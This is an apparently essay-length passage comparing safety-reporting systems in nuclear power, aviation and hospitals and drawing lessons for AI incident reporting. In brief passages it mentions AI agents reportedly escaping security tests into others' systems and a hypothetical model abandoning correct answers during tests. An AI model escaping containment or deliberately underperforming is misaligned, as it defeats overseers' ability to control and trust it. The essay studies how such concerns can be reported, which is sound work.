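On February 16, 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down for refueling and an inspection of the nozzles that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel. The operator, FirstEnergy, found that cooling water had leaked through cracks in three nozzles, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the reactor. When leaked water evaporates, the acid stays behind and can corrode steel.

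The acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid next to one nozzle, leaving only a stainless steel lining about 9.5 mm thick that was not designed to hold the vessel together. According to an NRC account, if the lining had failed, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant's emergency systems would have had to start.

Workers had recorded signs of corrosion for years. From 1999, rust and boric acid kept clogging filters and coolers in the reactor building, and staff kept cleaning or replacing them. The congressional watchdog GAO later published a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector had seen during refueling in 2000. So the main failure came after people had noticed signs of a problem. Staff had a plausible innocent explanation, because joints above the lid had leaked before. The brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*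 reports that in 1993 the industry and the NRC had considered this kind of damage and thought it unlikely, because they expected somebody to detect a leaking nozzle before the acid did much harm.

An NRC task force concluded that the damage had been preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary, lists the task force's reasons: the industry and the NRC had not followed up on relevant experience, the owner had not ensured that safety issues got enough attention, and the NRC had not put together the information available to it.

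A screening group can miss such a problem even when it grades every report sensibly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.1% chance of serious corrosion, and that each sign is four times as likely if the corrosion is real. One sign raises the chance to only 0.4%, which hardly justifies a long investigation. Five independent signs raise it to 51%. A group that considers each report alone could give all five a low grade and never notice that together they make serious corrosion more likely than not. If one leaky joint explains all five signs, they are not independent and the chance is much lower, but somebody has to check the joint to find out.

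The NRC responded in 2003 by strengthening its inspections of long-standing problems. Inspectors now trace some issues back at least five years, and are told to consider boric acid build-up as one example. They also look for signs that plant staff have come to accept damaged equipment, such as repeated repairs or decisions to use a part "as is".

These reviews address the missing connections but not the conflict of interest in grading. The people who grade reports at a plant usually work for the company that loses money when the reactor stops. A worker who thinks they graded her report too low therefore needs somewhere else to take it. Many plants have an employee concerns program outside the normal chain of command, and workers can also go directly to the NRC.

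Davis-Besse stayed shut until the spring of 2004, partly because the NRC wanted more progress on the plant's safety culture. According to an NRC fact sheet, the agency was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organizational problems.

### When the program fills up

The benchmarking report also shows how much the number of reports varied, even among six plants chosen as good performers. These annual figures are from 2000, and newer counts for individual plants are hard to find.

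| Plant | Staff | Condition reports | Reports per employee | Apparent cause evaluations | Root cause evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braidwood | 800 | 5,500 | 6.9 | 800 | 55 |
| Calvert Cliffs | 1,150 | 4,000 | 3.5 | 800 | 80 |
| McGuire | 1,100 | 4,800 | 4.4 | 1,600 | 60 |
| Millstone | 1,742 | 7,300 | 4.2 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Palo Verde | 2,100 | 3,000 | 1.4 | 2,600 | 40 |
| San Onofre | 1,800 | 18,000 | 10.0 | 600 | 20 |

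San Onofre counted every request that went through its single reporting process, including some that other plants would have handled elsewhere, so its total is not strictly comparable with theirs. Even so, the number of reports is a poor guide to the work they create. Suppose that screening a report takes 10 minutes, an apparent cause evaluation 10 hours and a root cause evaluation 200 hours. San Onofre would have spent about 13,000 hours a year on its 18,000 reports. Palo Verde would have spent about 34,500 hours on 3,000 reports, because it evaluated the cause of most of them. The times per task are invented, but they suggest that a plant can manage a very low reporting threshold if reports given the lowest grade require almost no work.

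Many plants nevertheless found that trivial entries and paperwork overwhelmed their programs. (Penalties for missed reports similarly encourage banks to report too much.) From 2016, the industry tried to scale back the programs. The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of plant operators, describes changes under which only conditions adverse to quality enter the program and everything else goes to processes such as work management. It reports that the Prairie Island plant cut its backlog by 90% and that Hope Creek halved the number of its root cause evaluations.

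Those results come from a group promoting the changes. A plant can also cut its backlog by 90% without repairing anything, by moving 900 of 1,000 open items onto another list. Prairie Island's business planning manager said the reduction let staff focus on significant issues and resolve them in good time, which would be a real benefit. Better evidence would be how long serious problems stayed open before and after the changes.

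The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft guidance, NEI 16-07, went further and would have let plants handle even some conditions adverse to quality outside the formal program. The NRC's *Observations on the Nuclear Energy Institute's Draft Technical Report NEI 16-07* (2017) did not endorse, accept or reject the draft, which the institute had sent only for information. But it warned that scattering such problems across several processes could make it harder for plants and inspectors to spot bad trends and growing backlogs. This objection is serious after Davis-Besse, because somebody who sees repeated acid deposits listed only on a cleaning schedule will probably treat them as a cleaning job.

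The NRC also objected that the draft called for a root cause analysis only if a significant condition was high-risk and its cause was unclear or complex. The agency pointed out that Criterion XVI requires plants to determine the cause of every significant condition, so a shallow investigation that missed the cause could break the law. On the whole, the industry was right that most reports deserve very little work, but it seems safer to keep them all in one searchable place and do less about each.

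The regulator has since reduced its inspections too. Changes it adopted in March 2026, together with others, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A special team now examines each plant's corrective action program every three years instead of every two, usually with two inspectors for a week. The NRC justified the cuts by citing the industry's improved performance. The cuts leave plants more responsible for noticing their own grading errors.

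### How the NRC handles disagreement among its own staff

The NRC has two formal ways for its own employees to dissent, similar to the procedure NASA adopted after Columbia. An employee can use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft document before the agency settles its position. Once the position is official, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion.

Few people use either. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about 10 cases a year or fewer, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. Staff resolve many disagreements informally, so this doesn't mean that thousands of objections go unheard. Even so, the number is strikingly small compared with condition reports. Unlike a mechanic who reports a patch of oil, an NRC engineer who files a non-concurrence has to contradict colleagues, arguing in writing that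 they are about to make a mistake.

Some employees who used the non-concurrence process believed they had suffered for it. In a 2013 survey of people who had used it, 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews afterward, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The group was small, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. In an earlier audit, the agency's inspector general examined the appraisals themselves and confirmed that several employees' ratings had fallen right after they filed, but could not establish that the filing was the reason.

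Feedback from staff who had filed differing professional opinions seemed more positive. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there and was pleased with their answers. The survey didn't include anyone who had left, perhaps over the dispute.

The agency's own study of reprisals, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), covers employees in general. In 1994, only 25% thought the climate favored using the differing professional opinion process, and some called filing a differing opinion "suicidal to your career". By 2015, 77% thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC, up from 45% in 1998 but not significantly higher than in 2009. About 62% would have used one of the two formal routes. Roughly 15% would not, and 82% of them (about 12% of all respondents) gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

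The study also surveyed people who had used the processes and found that many believed they had been excluded from work or passed over for career opportunities. The NRC redacted the percentages because so few people had responded that the figures might identify them. The study concluded that the data did not show widespread reprisal, but that fear of reprisal might keep employees quiet.

In March 2026, the NRC changed both processes to make them faster. A non-concurrence used to take 59 business days, and the target is now 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion was 135 business days, which the agency did not always meet, and is now 11 to 21. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days. The staff who handle a case now work on nothing else until they finish, which is probably the most useful change for someone waiting for an answer.

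A new screening tool ranks each case by safety significance, so that important disagreements get more resources. Congress had asked for this kind of proportionality, and a workshop report by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) also argued for it. The ranking works well for a dispute over the wording of a minor document, but the two sides often disagree about significance itself. If an engineer thinks the agency underrates a hazard, the case may get a low rank because the tool reflects the agency's view. In 1993, for example, an engineer who worried about acid eating through a reactor lid would have been disagreeing with both the industry and the NRC, which considered the risk low.

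The faster process has operated amid disputes over the wider reforms. An NRC staff paper on the inspection changes records a non-concurrence about how to screen minor findings, and a September letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes a request to the agency for non-concurrences filed by its staff. The trial cases show that the new process can produce an answer in under two weeks. However, the earlier complaints were mostly about what happened to objectors afterward, and there appears to be no survey of how people who used the new process fared.

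## Aviation: confidential reports to a neutral body

The NRC judges objections from its own employees, but pilots in the United States can report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't employ or license them and can't fine them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976 for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which pays for it.

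### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in a storm. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In *Secret is safe*, a 2018 article from the pilots' association AOPA, Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, says that United had also told the FAA that crews found the wording confusing, but that the FAA didn't know what to do with the information.

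The FAA started its own reporting program in the spring of 1975. It promised not to punish people who reported promptly, with exceptions such as crimes and reckless flying. By Connell's account, nobody sent it a report in the first six months.

From 1968 to 1971, the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft, but after about a year it withdrew the immunity it had offered. Reports then fell so sharply that the scheme became useless (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Participants also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports.

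NASA had no enforcement role, and its Ames Research Center in California was already studying human error in flight. The new system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). The change of recipient looks like the main reason people reported, since the FAA had already offered a waiver of punishment in 1975, but endorsements from pilots' and controllers' organizations may have mattered as much as NASA's reputation. The FAA had persuaded these organizations to recommend the system, partly by agreeing to keep the names of airlines out of the database.

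NASA was neutral about other people's aircraft, of course. Its shuttle engineers had no comparable outsider to go to in 2003.

### What happens to a report

In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot describes the kind of event the system is meant for. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, and the pilot mistook an instruction to stay out of some airspace for permission to enter it. Nothing dramatic happened, but the same confusion could have worse consequences for someone else.

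A report like this takes about 30 minutes to write. The form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. They look first for urgent hazards and also group reports about the same event. If something is unclear, an analyst may phone the reporter.

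The analyst then sends the strip back, stamped with the date, as proof that the person reported. NASA keeps no copy of the strip. Analysts also delete other identifying details and often replace airport names with "ZZZ". Deciding what to delete takes knowledge of flying, because an unusual route or fault can identify a crew as surely as a name. Finally, NASA destroys the original report.

If a reported hazard seems serious, NASA sends an alert to whoever could fix it, such as an airport or the FAA. NASA can't order anyone to act. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport replied that a stretch of pavement near a runway met the standards, but agreed to enlarge and move the X painted on it so that pilots wouldn't mistake the pavement for a usable surface.

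Analysts are not allowed to check a report with anyone except the person who filed it, so nobody has to prove a concern before NASA accepts it. Reynard, then the system's director, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that his staff could not define a "trivial" report, because reports that looked trivial alone had later helped to reveal something important. In one early case, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet at night, and the pilot then learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA connected the two, as nobody did at Davis-Besse, and told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

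NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a September 2025 filing, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 reports a year. Airlines forward about 85% of these from their own reporting programs. By April 2026, NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

Few reports lead directly to an alert. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. In the first quarter of operation, it issued 130 alerts, or one for every 11 reports, and recipients were acting on 70 of them. The rate may have fallen because most reports now describe familiar mistakes. NASA publishes only some of the other reports in its searchable database, about 7% of all reports according to AOPA.

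### What protection a reporter gets

The FAA gives reporters two protections, set out in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The first is that the FAA will not ask NASA for the report and may not use it, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the names attached.

The FAA may still learn of the same mistake some other way, for example from a controller. The second protection covers this. The FAA can record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if all of these hold:

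- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an event showing that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

A person with a recorded violation is ineligible for this second protection for the next five years. It does not apply to controllers covered by their own program, and it does not stop employers from disciplining anyone.

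Until 1979, the waiver protected everybody involved in an event if one person reported it. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, wanted to abolish the waiver because it had blocked 116 enforcement cases against airline pilots in two years, while the agency completed 324. He also complained that an airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. A congressman replied that in more than a quarter of the blocked cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA about a report in time. They compromised on a waiver that protected only the reporter.

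Bond saw the blank forms as abuse, but they also got reports out of pilots who weren't sure they had done anything wrong. The model of the decision to report shows why that might matter. Suppose the waiver is worth *w* to the reporter, like an insurance policy, whether or not her concern turns out to be real. The threshold becomes (*c* + *f* − *w*) / (*h* × *b* + *f*). With *b* at 100 as before, and other numbers invented:

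| Channel | *c* | *f* | *h* | *w* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can punish her | 5 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 36% |
| Neutral recipient that can fix problems | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 13% |
| Neutral recipient that can only send alerts | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 58% |
| The same, with a waiver | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 8% |

A recipient without power is safer to tell but less able to act, and that drawback can outweigh the added safety. In aviation, the waiver of penalties makes up for this by giving people another reason to report. But the hypothetical researcher with three odd transcripts has broken no rule, so a waiver wouldn't help her. She would need to believe that the recipient's alerts get results.

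The waiver probably matters less to pilots than the model implies. About 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions, according to AOPA, and the number of reports kept growing after 1979 despite the waiver's narrower terms. Pilots also have an unusually direct interest in fixing hazards because they are on the aircraft. Reynard thought a system like this could conceivably start without a waiver, but not without the ban on using reports against people.

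### Calling the reporter back

NASA's system, often described as anonymous, is confidential at first. NASA knows who wrote a report for a few days, then removes the name. The delay lets analysts ask the reporter questions. In 1979, they wanted to phone the reporter in about 16% of cases and reached about 70% of those people. They could therefore clarify about 11% of all reports, which would have stayed unclear if they had been anonymous from the start.

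Uncertain concerns probably need more follow-up questions than most. An analyst reading about the three transcripts would want to know whether the abandoned answers were correct, whether the model had run out of room to write, and whether the three tasks had anything in common. A ten-minute call with the reporter might show that the problem was a formatting error. Without that call, the analyst has to guess, and a cautious guess either wastes a developer's time or leaves the report ignored. *National Confidential Reporting Schemes* adds that people can more easily misuse anonymous reports for purposes other than safety.

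Two-way anonymous messaging restores part of this. The reporter gets a case number and a password, and can log in later to answer questions without giving a name. Many company hotlines, including OpenAI's Integrity Line, let the company write back in a similar way. But this works only if the reporter logs in again. If half of reporters do, the recipient gets answers about 80 of the 160 unclear reports, probably more slowly than by phone. The recipient also can't easily confirm that the reporter works where she says she does, and each answer may help identify her.

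Messaging does have one advantage over NASA's method, because a message box could stay open until the case ends. Once NASA returns the strip, it can't ask the reporter anything further, or tell her six months later that an airport moved its markings because of her report. Reynard writes that in the 1990s NASA sent back the strip with new forms, a letter of thanks and the monthly newsletter, *Callback*, which shows readers what other people's reports achieved. The newsletter gives pilots as a group good feedback but tells a reporter little about what her own report achieved.

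The confidential approach also requires more trust at the start. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. A new body would have no such record, so its first reporters would take a risk that today's pilots don't.

### When company, union and regulator judge together

Most reports now reach NASA through an airline's own program. Since 1997, airlines and repair stations have been able to set up an Aviation Safety Action Program with the FAA and, usually, a union. A committee of their representatives reads staff reports and tries to agree on a response, such as extra training for a crew. The programs aim to correct problems instead of punishing people. In 2021, 262 operators had 767 of these programs, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021).

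This looks like the opposite of NASA's approach, since the regulator and the employer both sit on the committee. But unlike NASA, the committee can ask about the company's procedures, find out what happened and fix the problem. The union's seat presumably makes the arrangement tolerable for pilots, because their representative sees how the regulator and the employer treat each report.

In *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, NASA lists the weaknesses of programs closed to outsiders. Fear of liability can distort what people report and what investigators conclude. A company may suppress information that makes it look bad, and unless it shares what it learns, other companies never hear about it. United's warning before the TWA crash had stayed inside such a program. NASA has an obvious interest in this argument, but most airline programs seem to agree that companies need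 to share what they learn, since they send their reports on.

For an AI developer, combining an internal committee with an outside body looks better than having either alone. The committee could rerun the researcher's test this week, and the outside body could notice that staff at two other companies had seen the same thing. The committee's third seat, for a staff representative, is hard to fill because few AI researchers have a union. If managers choose the representative, a nervous employee has little reason to trust the committee, so the staff could elect one instead.

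### Counting reports does not count problems

The number of reports depends both on how often something happens and on how often people choose to report it, so a rise in reports doesn't show which has increased. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, presumably mostly because the pandemic grounded aircraft. Controllers wrote 44.5% of the reports in the system's first years but only 3% in February 2026. They still see problems, but they have had their own reporting program for years.

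One credible report can still show that a failure is possible, and the details often explain why it happened. A flight recorder shows that a crew descended too early, and the crew can explain that they thought they had permission. By 2021, 46 US operators also had FAA-approved programs that collected data from routine flights. Such data is a much better way to find out how often crews descend too early. AI developers could divide the work similarly. If a researcher reports that a model seems to abandon correct answers, an automated search of every transcript can count how often it does so.

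The reporting system's achievements are equally hard to count. Bond said in 1979 that his regional directors had unanimously found nothing significant in the reports that they didn't already know. But they had reason to dislike the system, because it had lost them cases. NASA credits the system with contributing to the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, but that claim comes from an anniversary newsletter, and regulators might have written the rule anyway. Individual repairs, such as the one at Las Vegas, are better evidence, though nobody can say how many crashes they prevented.

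### Copying the system in hospitals

In May 2000, NASA agreed to run a similar system for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which operates hospitals for US military veterans (Connell 2002, *The NASA/VA Collaboration to Improve Patient Safety*). SpaceNews reported that by March 2002 the VA was introducing the system at most of its medical facilities, as an outside complement to its internal reporting.

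That arrangement has ended, and neither agency seems to have explained publicly when or why. NASA now offers the service to any private or federal medical facility, according to its *Patient Safety Reporting System*. Health.mil's *Defense Health Agency, Veterans Health Administration Collaboration Standardizes Patient Safety Reporting* (2024) describes the application that the VA uses and shares with the military's health agency.

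One plausible explanation is that the VA needed NASA less than the airlines did. The VA owns its hospitals, so it could spread a warning among them without an intermediary. It also had an internal system that accepted close calls, and staff may have seen little point in reporting twice. If so, a neutral body is most useful where competitors don't share information and people distrust whoever would otherwise receive their reports. AI developers seem closer to the airlines in both respects.

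NASA also runs a version of this system for railroads and expects it to receive about 4,000 reports a year. It depends on separate agreements between the rail regulator and individual railroads. These agreements apparently protect reporters from their employers as well as from fines. An AI researcher would need the same protection, because she has far more to fear from her company than from a regulator.

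### Proposals for AI

In August 2026, an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organizations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, after AI agents escaped from security tests into other people's systems. Members would share information about incidents by set deadlines, including 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend controls.

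An Nvidia executive said that the alliance had modeled SAFE on NASA's system. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) paraphrases the executive as saying that investigators in that system can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder. But NASA's analysts work from what people tell them and don't investigate. SAFE, as reported, would collect accounts of incidents from companies, so the researcher could not use it to report her transcripts. Collecting those accounts may well be worth doing. Under one draft rule, which closely fits the events of July 2026, believing an environment was simulated does not excuse a company from reporting.

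An earlier proposal comes closer. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggested a voluntary federal hub whose forms would allow as much detail as possible but require very little. Contributors could give their names only to the hub's staff, much as pilots do with NASA. The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a voluntary hub, partly inspired by NASA's system. OpenAI's policy would probably also protect staff who report to a federal hub, since the hub would be a government body.

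The recipient would need to be an agency that understands AI models but cannot fine the companies that build them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and another kind of agency as one of the main design questions. The FAA's experience in 1975 is a strong argument for choosing an agency other than the regulator, at least for reports from individuals.

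Removing names from reports would protect an AI researcher much less than it protects a pilot, because so few companies build the most advanced models. To use invented numbers, if there are 60,000 airline pilots, one in 10 flies the type of aircraft in a report, and one in 20 of those used the airport in the report that month, then 300 people could have written it. If five AI developers each have 200 people who read transcripts before a launch, but only one company is about to launch a model and one in 40 of its readers worked on the test in question, then only five people could have written the report.

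Statistical methods can protect people in small teams when they answer simple questions, but they don't hide the identifying details in a narrative report. An analyst could delete the launch date and the name of the test to bring the number of possible authors back to 1,000. The neutral body could still alert all five developers and ask whether their models ever abandon correct answers during tests, without revealing where the question came from. Waiting until someone at a second company reported the same thing would be safer still, but the launch is nine days away, and reading the report at NASA's pace could take seven of those days.

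## Hospitals: when being worried is reason enough to call

A hospital patient who is getting worse may need help in less than five hours, much sooner than the five working days NASA's analysts have to read a pilot's report. Many hospitals therefore let ward staff summon help directly. A nurse calls a number, and a rapid response team, usually including a doctor and a nurse with emergency or intensive care experience, comes to the bedside. The ward nurse can call because a measurement such as the patient's pulse has crossed a set limit or, in many hospitals, simply because she is worried.

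Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first of these teams in 1989. According to *Rapid response systems*, nurses had long noticed patients who were "going off", but nobody had trained them to act on the signs or given them the authority to. They relied on junior doctors, who often knew little about advanced resuscitation. Problems then moved up by seniority, and consulting another specialist could take hours or days.

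### What the caller does not have to prove

Imagine a man two days after bowel surgery. His pulse is 110, his upper blood pressure reading is 105, and he takes 24 breaths a minute. He is not close to any of the limits for calling the team in the largest trial of hospital emergency teams, which were a pulse above 140, an upper blood pressure reading below 90 or more than 36 breaths a minute. But the nurse who looked after him yesterday notices that he has stopped complaining about the food and that his skin looks grayer, though she can't say what is wrong.

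If worry is reason enough, the nurse calls. The team examines the patient, takes blood and asks her what has changed. If he has an infection, treatment starts early. If they find nothing, they tell her what to watch for and leave. She reports what she noticed, and the team investigates. Her call obliges them to look, whereas the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had to show a "mandatory need" first. Like the mechanic who reports a patch of oil at a nuclear plant, she can hardly be wrong, because she has claimed only that she is worried, and that should lower her threshold for reporting.

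Not every hospital lets nurses call because of worry alone, and some systems leave worry out altogether. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) describes some systems in which worry alone is enough and others that add it to a combined score. The combined score restores much of the burden of proof, because the patient's vital signs must also be getting worse before the nurse can call.

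Douw and colleagues also reviewed 18 studies to find out what nurses mean by worry, and sorted the 37 signs they found into ten groups. Some signs can almost be measured, such as a patient needing more oxygen to keep the same level in his blood. Others would seem out of place on a form, such as a patient pressing the buzzer more often or having a certain look in the eyes. In the last group, the nurse is convinced that something is wrong but can't say why. A decade later, Byrne, Massey and colleagues still found in *When Nurses Worry* (2025) that the meaning of worry is not always clear. Hospitals have evidently managed to use worry as a criterion without a clear definition.

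### The MERIT trial

MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to continue as before. After two months of baseline measurements, the first group trained staff for four months with lectures, videos and booklets. Staff carried the criteria for calling the team, which included serious worry about any patient, on their ID badges. The investigators then measured outcomes over six months.

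Staff called for help far more often in hospitals with the new teams, making 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the rate of the main outcome, which combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care, hardly differed. It was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

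After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 admissions to 1.9 more. If the gap were real, there would be roughly ten extra calls for every event prevented, which most hospitals would consider worthwhile.

The trial was probably too small. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) explain in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated* that the investigators had planned to detect a 30% reduction. The events were rarer than expected and the hospitals more varied, so detecting it would have taken more than 100 hospitals. The control hospitals' cardiac arrest teams may also have been doing some of the same work as medical emergency teams.

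Staff also missed many opportunities to call. The team visited only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports a fall in long-term mortality at a single hospital that prepared for 12 months instead of MERIT's four and had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times the rate in MERIT. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, linked the teams to fewer deaths across a large hospital network in Victoria after two years of service. Neither study was randomized, and cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell in MERIT's two groups combined, so improvement over time is weak evidence that the teams caused it.

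Some of the MERIT investigators later looked for a benefit in the hospitals that had started out worst (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009, *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*). They found that among hospitals with teams, each additional event at baseline was associated with 0.59 fewer events afterward. One hospital's rate fell from 15.4 to 5.9 events per 1,000 admissions. But a hospital that has an unusually bad two months will probably improve anyway, and for cardiac arrests the control hospitals had much the same pattern. A conventional comparison of hospitals with above-average and below-average baselines found almost no significant differences.

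Giving hospital staff a response team, training, and permission to call when worried clearly gets them to call. MERIT did not establish that patients do better as a result. It also tested these measures as a package, so it can't show what the worry criterion contributed.

### How often worried nurses are right

Letting staff call on worry alone would be a poor rule if their worry rarely meant something was wrong. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign*, asked nurses on four units of a Mayo Clinic hospital to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever it changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, defined as a score of 3 or 4, or a score of 2 with a request for a clinician to come.

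Three reviewers, who didn't know the score, then judged from the records whether each patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. A majority agreed with the nurse in 380 cases, or 77%, so there were about three false alarms for every ten confirmed concerns. Nurses in their first year were right 68% of the time, and more experienced nurses 79%.

That standard is fairly generous, because the reviewers asked whether the patient needed a visit, not whether a disaster followed. Worry looks much less precise when judged by transfers to intensive care. The risk of a transfer was ordinarily 0.15% per patient-day, and it was 5.8%, or 38 times higher, when the score was 4. About 94% of the most worrying patient-days still did not end in intensive care, though some of those patients may have avoided it because the nurse spoke up.

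Unlike the severity grades that nuclear plants leave to a screening group, the score grades how worried a nurse is, which she can report without knowing how dangerous the patient's condition is. When a bedside nurse and a senior nurse scored the same patient, they chose the same number 70% of the time and agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating.

When a nurse's worry rose to a high score of 4 during a shift, she called the patient's usual clinician in 98% of cases, but the clinician came to the bedside in only 43%. Some of these problems could no doubt be handled by phone. But the clinician could choose whether to come, while a rapid response team has to come when called.

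Dutch research suggests that nurses' worry also adds information to the measurements. Of 3,522 surgical patients, 102 died unexpectedly or had an unplanned transfer to intensive or high-dependency care. An early warning score combines vital signs such as pulse and temperature into one number. It would rate a random patient from the 102 as being at higher risk than a random patient from the rest 86% of the time. Nurses' worry alone would do so 81% of the time. Combining the two with a checklist of the signs behind the worry raised the figure to 91%.

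*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) examined what nurses on three wards did when they were worried about a patient. Over a year, nurses recorded worry in 605 of the 18,727 measurements where vital signs were normal, and they called a doctor in 62 of those 605 cases. More than half of the calls led to a necessary intervention. Nobody knows how many of the other 543 cases also warranted a call. The nurses may have been good at choosing when to call, or they may have waited for an abnormal vital sign to justify calling.

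### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, in an English hospital where staff had not heeded her parents' worries. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier (NHS England, *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months*, 2026). Martha's Rule now lets patients, families and staff ask for a rapid review by a different team when they think nobody is responding to their concerns. Staff can use it as an appeal, which OpenAI's policy on raising concerns does not provide.

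NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) records 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026, 72% of them from families and carers. Reviewers judged that 4,336 of all the calls concerned an acute deterioration. Of these, 574 led to a transfer, mostly to more intensive or specialist care, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment, such as antibiotics, fluids or a scan. In total, 2,504 calls, or 19% of all those recorded, led to a change in care for a patient who was getting worse.

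The rate of false alarms depends heavily on what counts as a useful call.

| What counts as useful | Useful calls | Other calls per useful call |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer of care | 574 | 22.5 |
| Any change in care for acute deterioration | 2,504 | 4.4 |
| Any acute deterioration, even if care stayed the same | 4,336 | 2.1 |
| Acute deterioration or another clinical concern, such as a delayed test | 7,676 | 0.8 |

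The second row is probably the fairest for comparing the rule with other alarms, but it undercounts the benefits, since a call about a late medicine isn't really a false alarm. On the other hand, there was no control group, and a doctor might have spotted some of the deteriorating patients an hour later without any call.

About 60% of staff calls concerned an acute deterioration, compared with 29% of calls from families and 20% from patients. But families made 2,814 of the calls about acute deterioration, more than twice as many as staff, so their lower accuracy isn't a reason for hospitals to discourage them from calling.

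From June 2025, hospitals also recorded whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered help without the call. The score would not have done so in 1,816 of the 2,255 acute deterioration calls with a score on record. Yet 69% of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment, compared with 82% of the calls where the score would have triggered help. These figures exclude calls that reviewers decided were not about acute deterioration, so they overstate how often a worry without a triggering score proves right.

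The growing number of calls doesn't seem to have crowded out the useful ones. By July 2025, 5,583 calls had led to 1,058 changes in care, also 19%, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (2025). But the share judged to be acute deterioration fell from 41% to 32% as the total grew, so the evidence is mixed. NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) also warns against comparing editions, and the outcome categories changed between them.

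The total had passed 19,000 calls by July 2026, and that month had a record 1,678, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The NHS plans to extend the rule to every emergency department by March 2028. In a pilot at seven hospital trusts, people made 69 calls in about half a year, and the departments needed no additional clinical staff. A three-year national study of how the rule works began in July.

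### Why staff still hesitate

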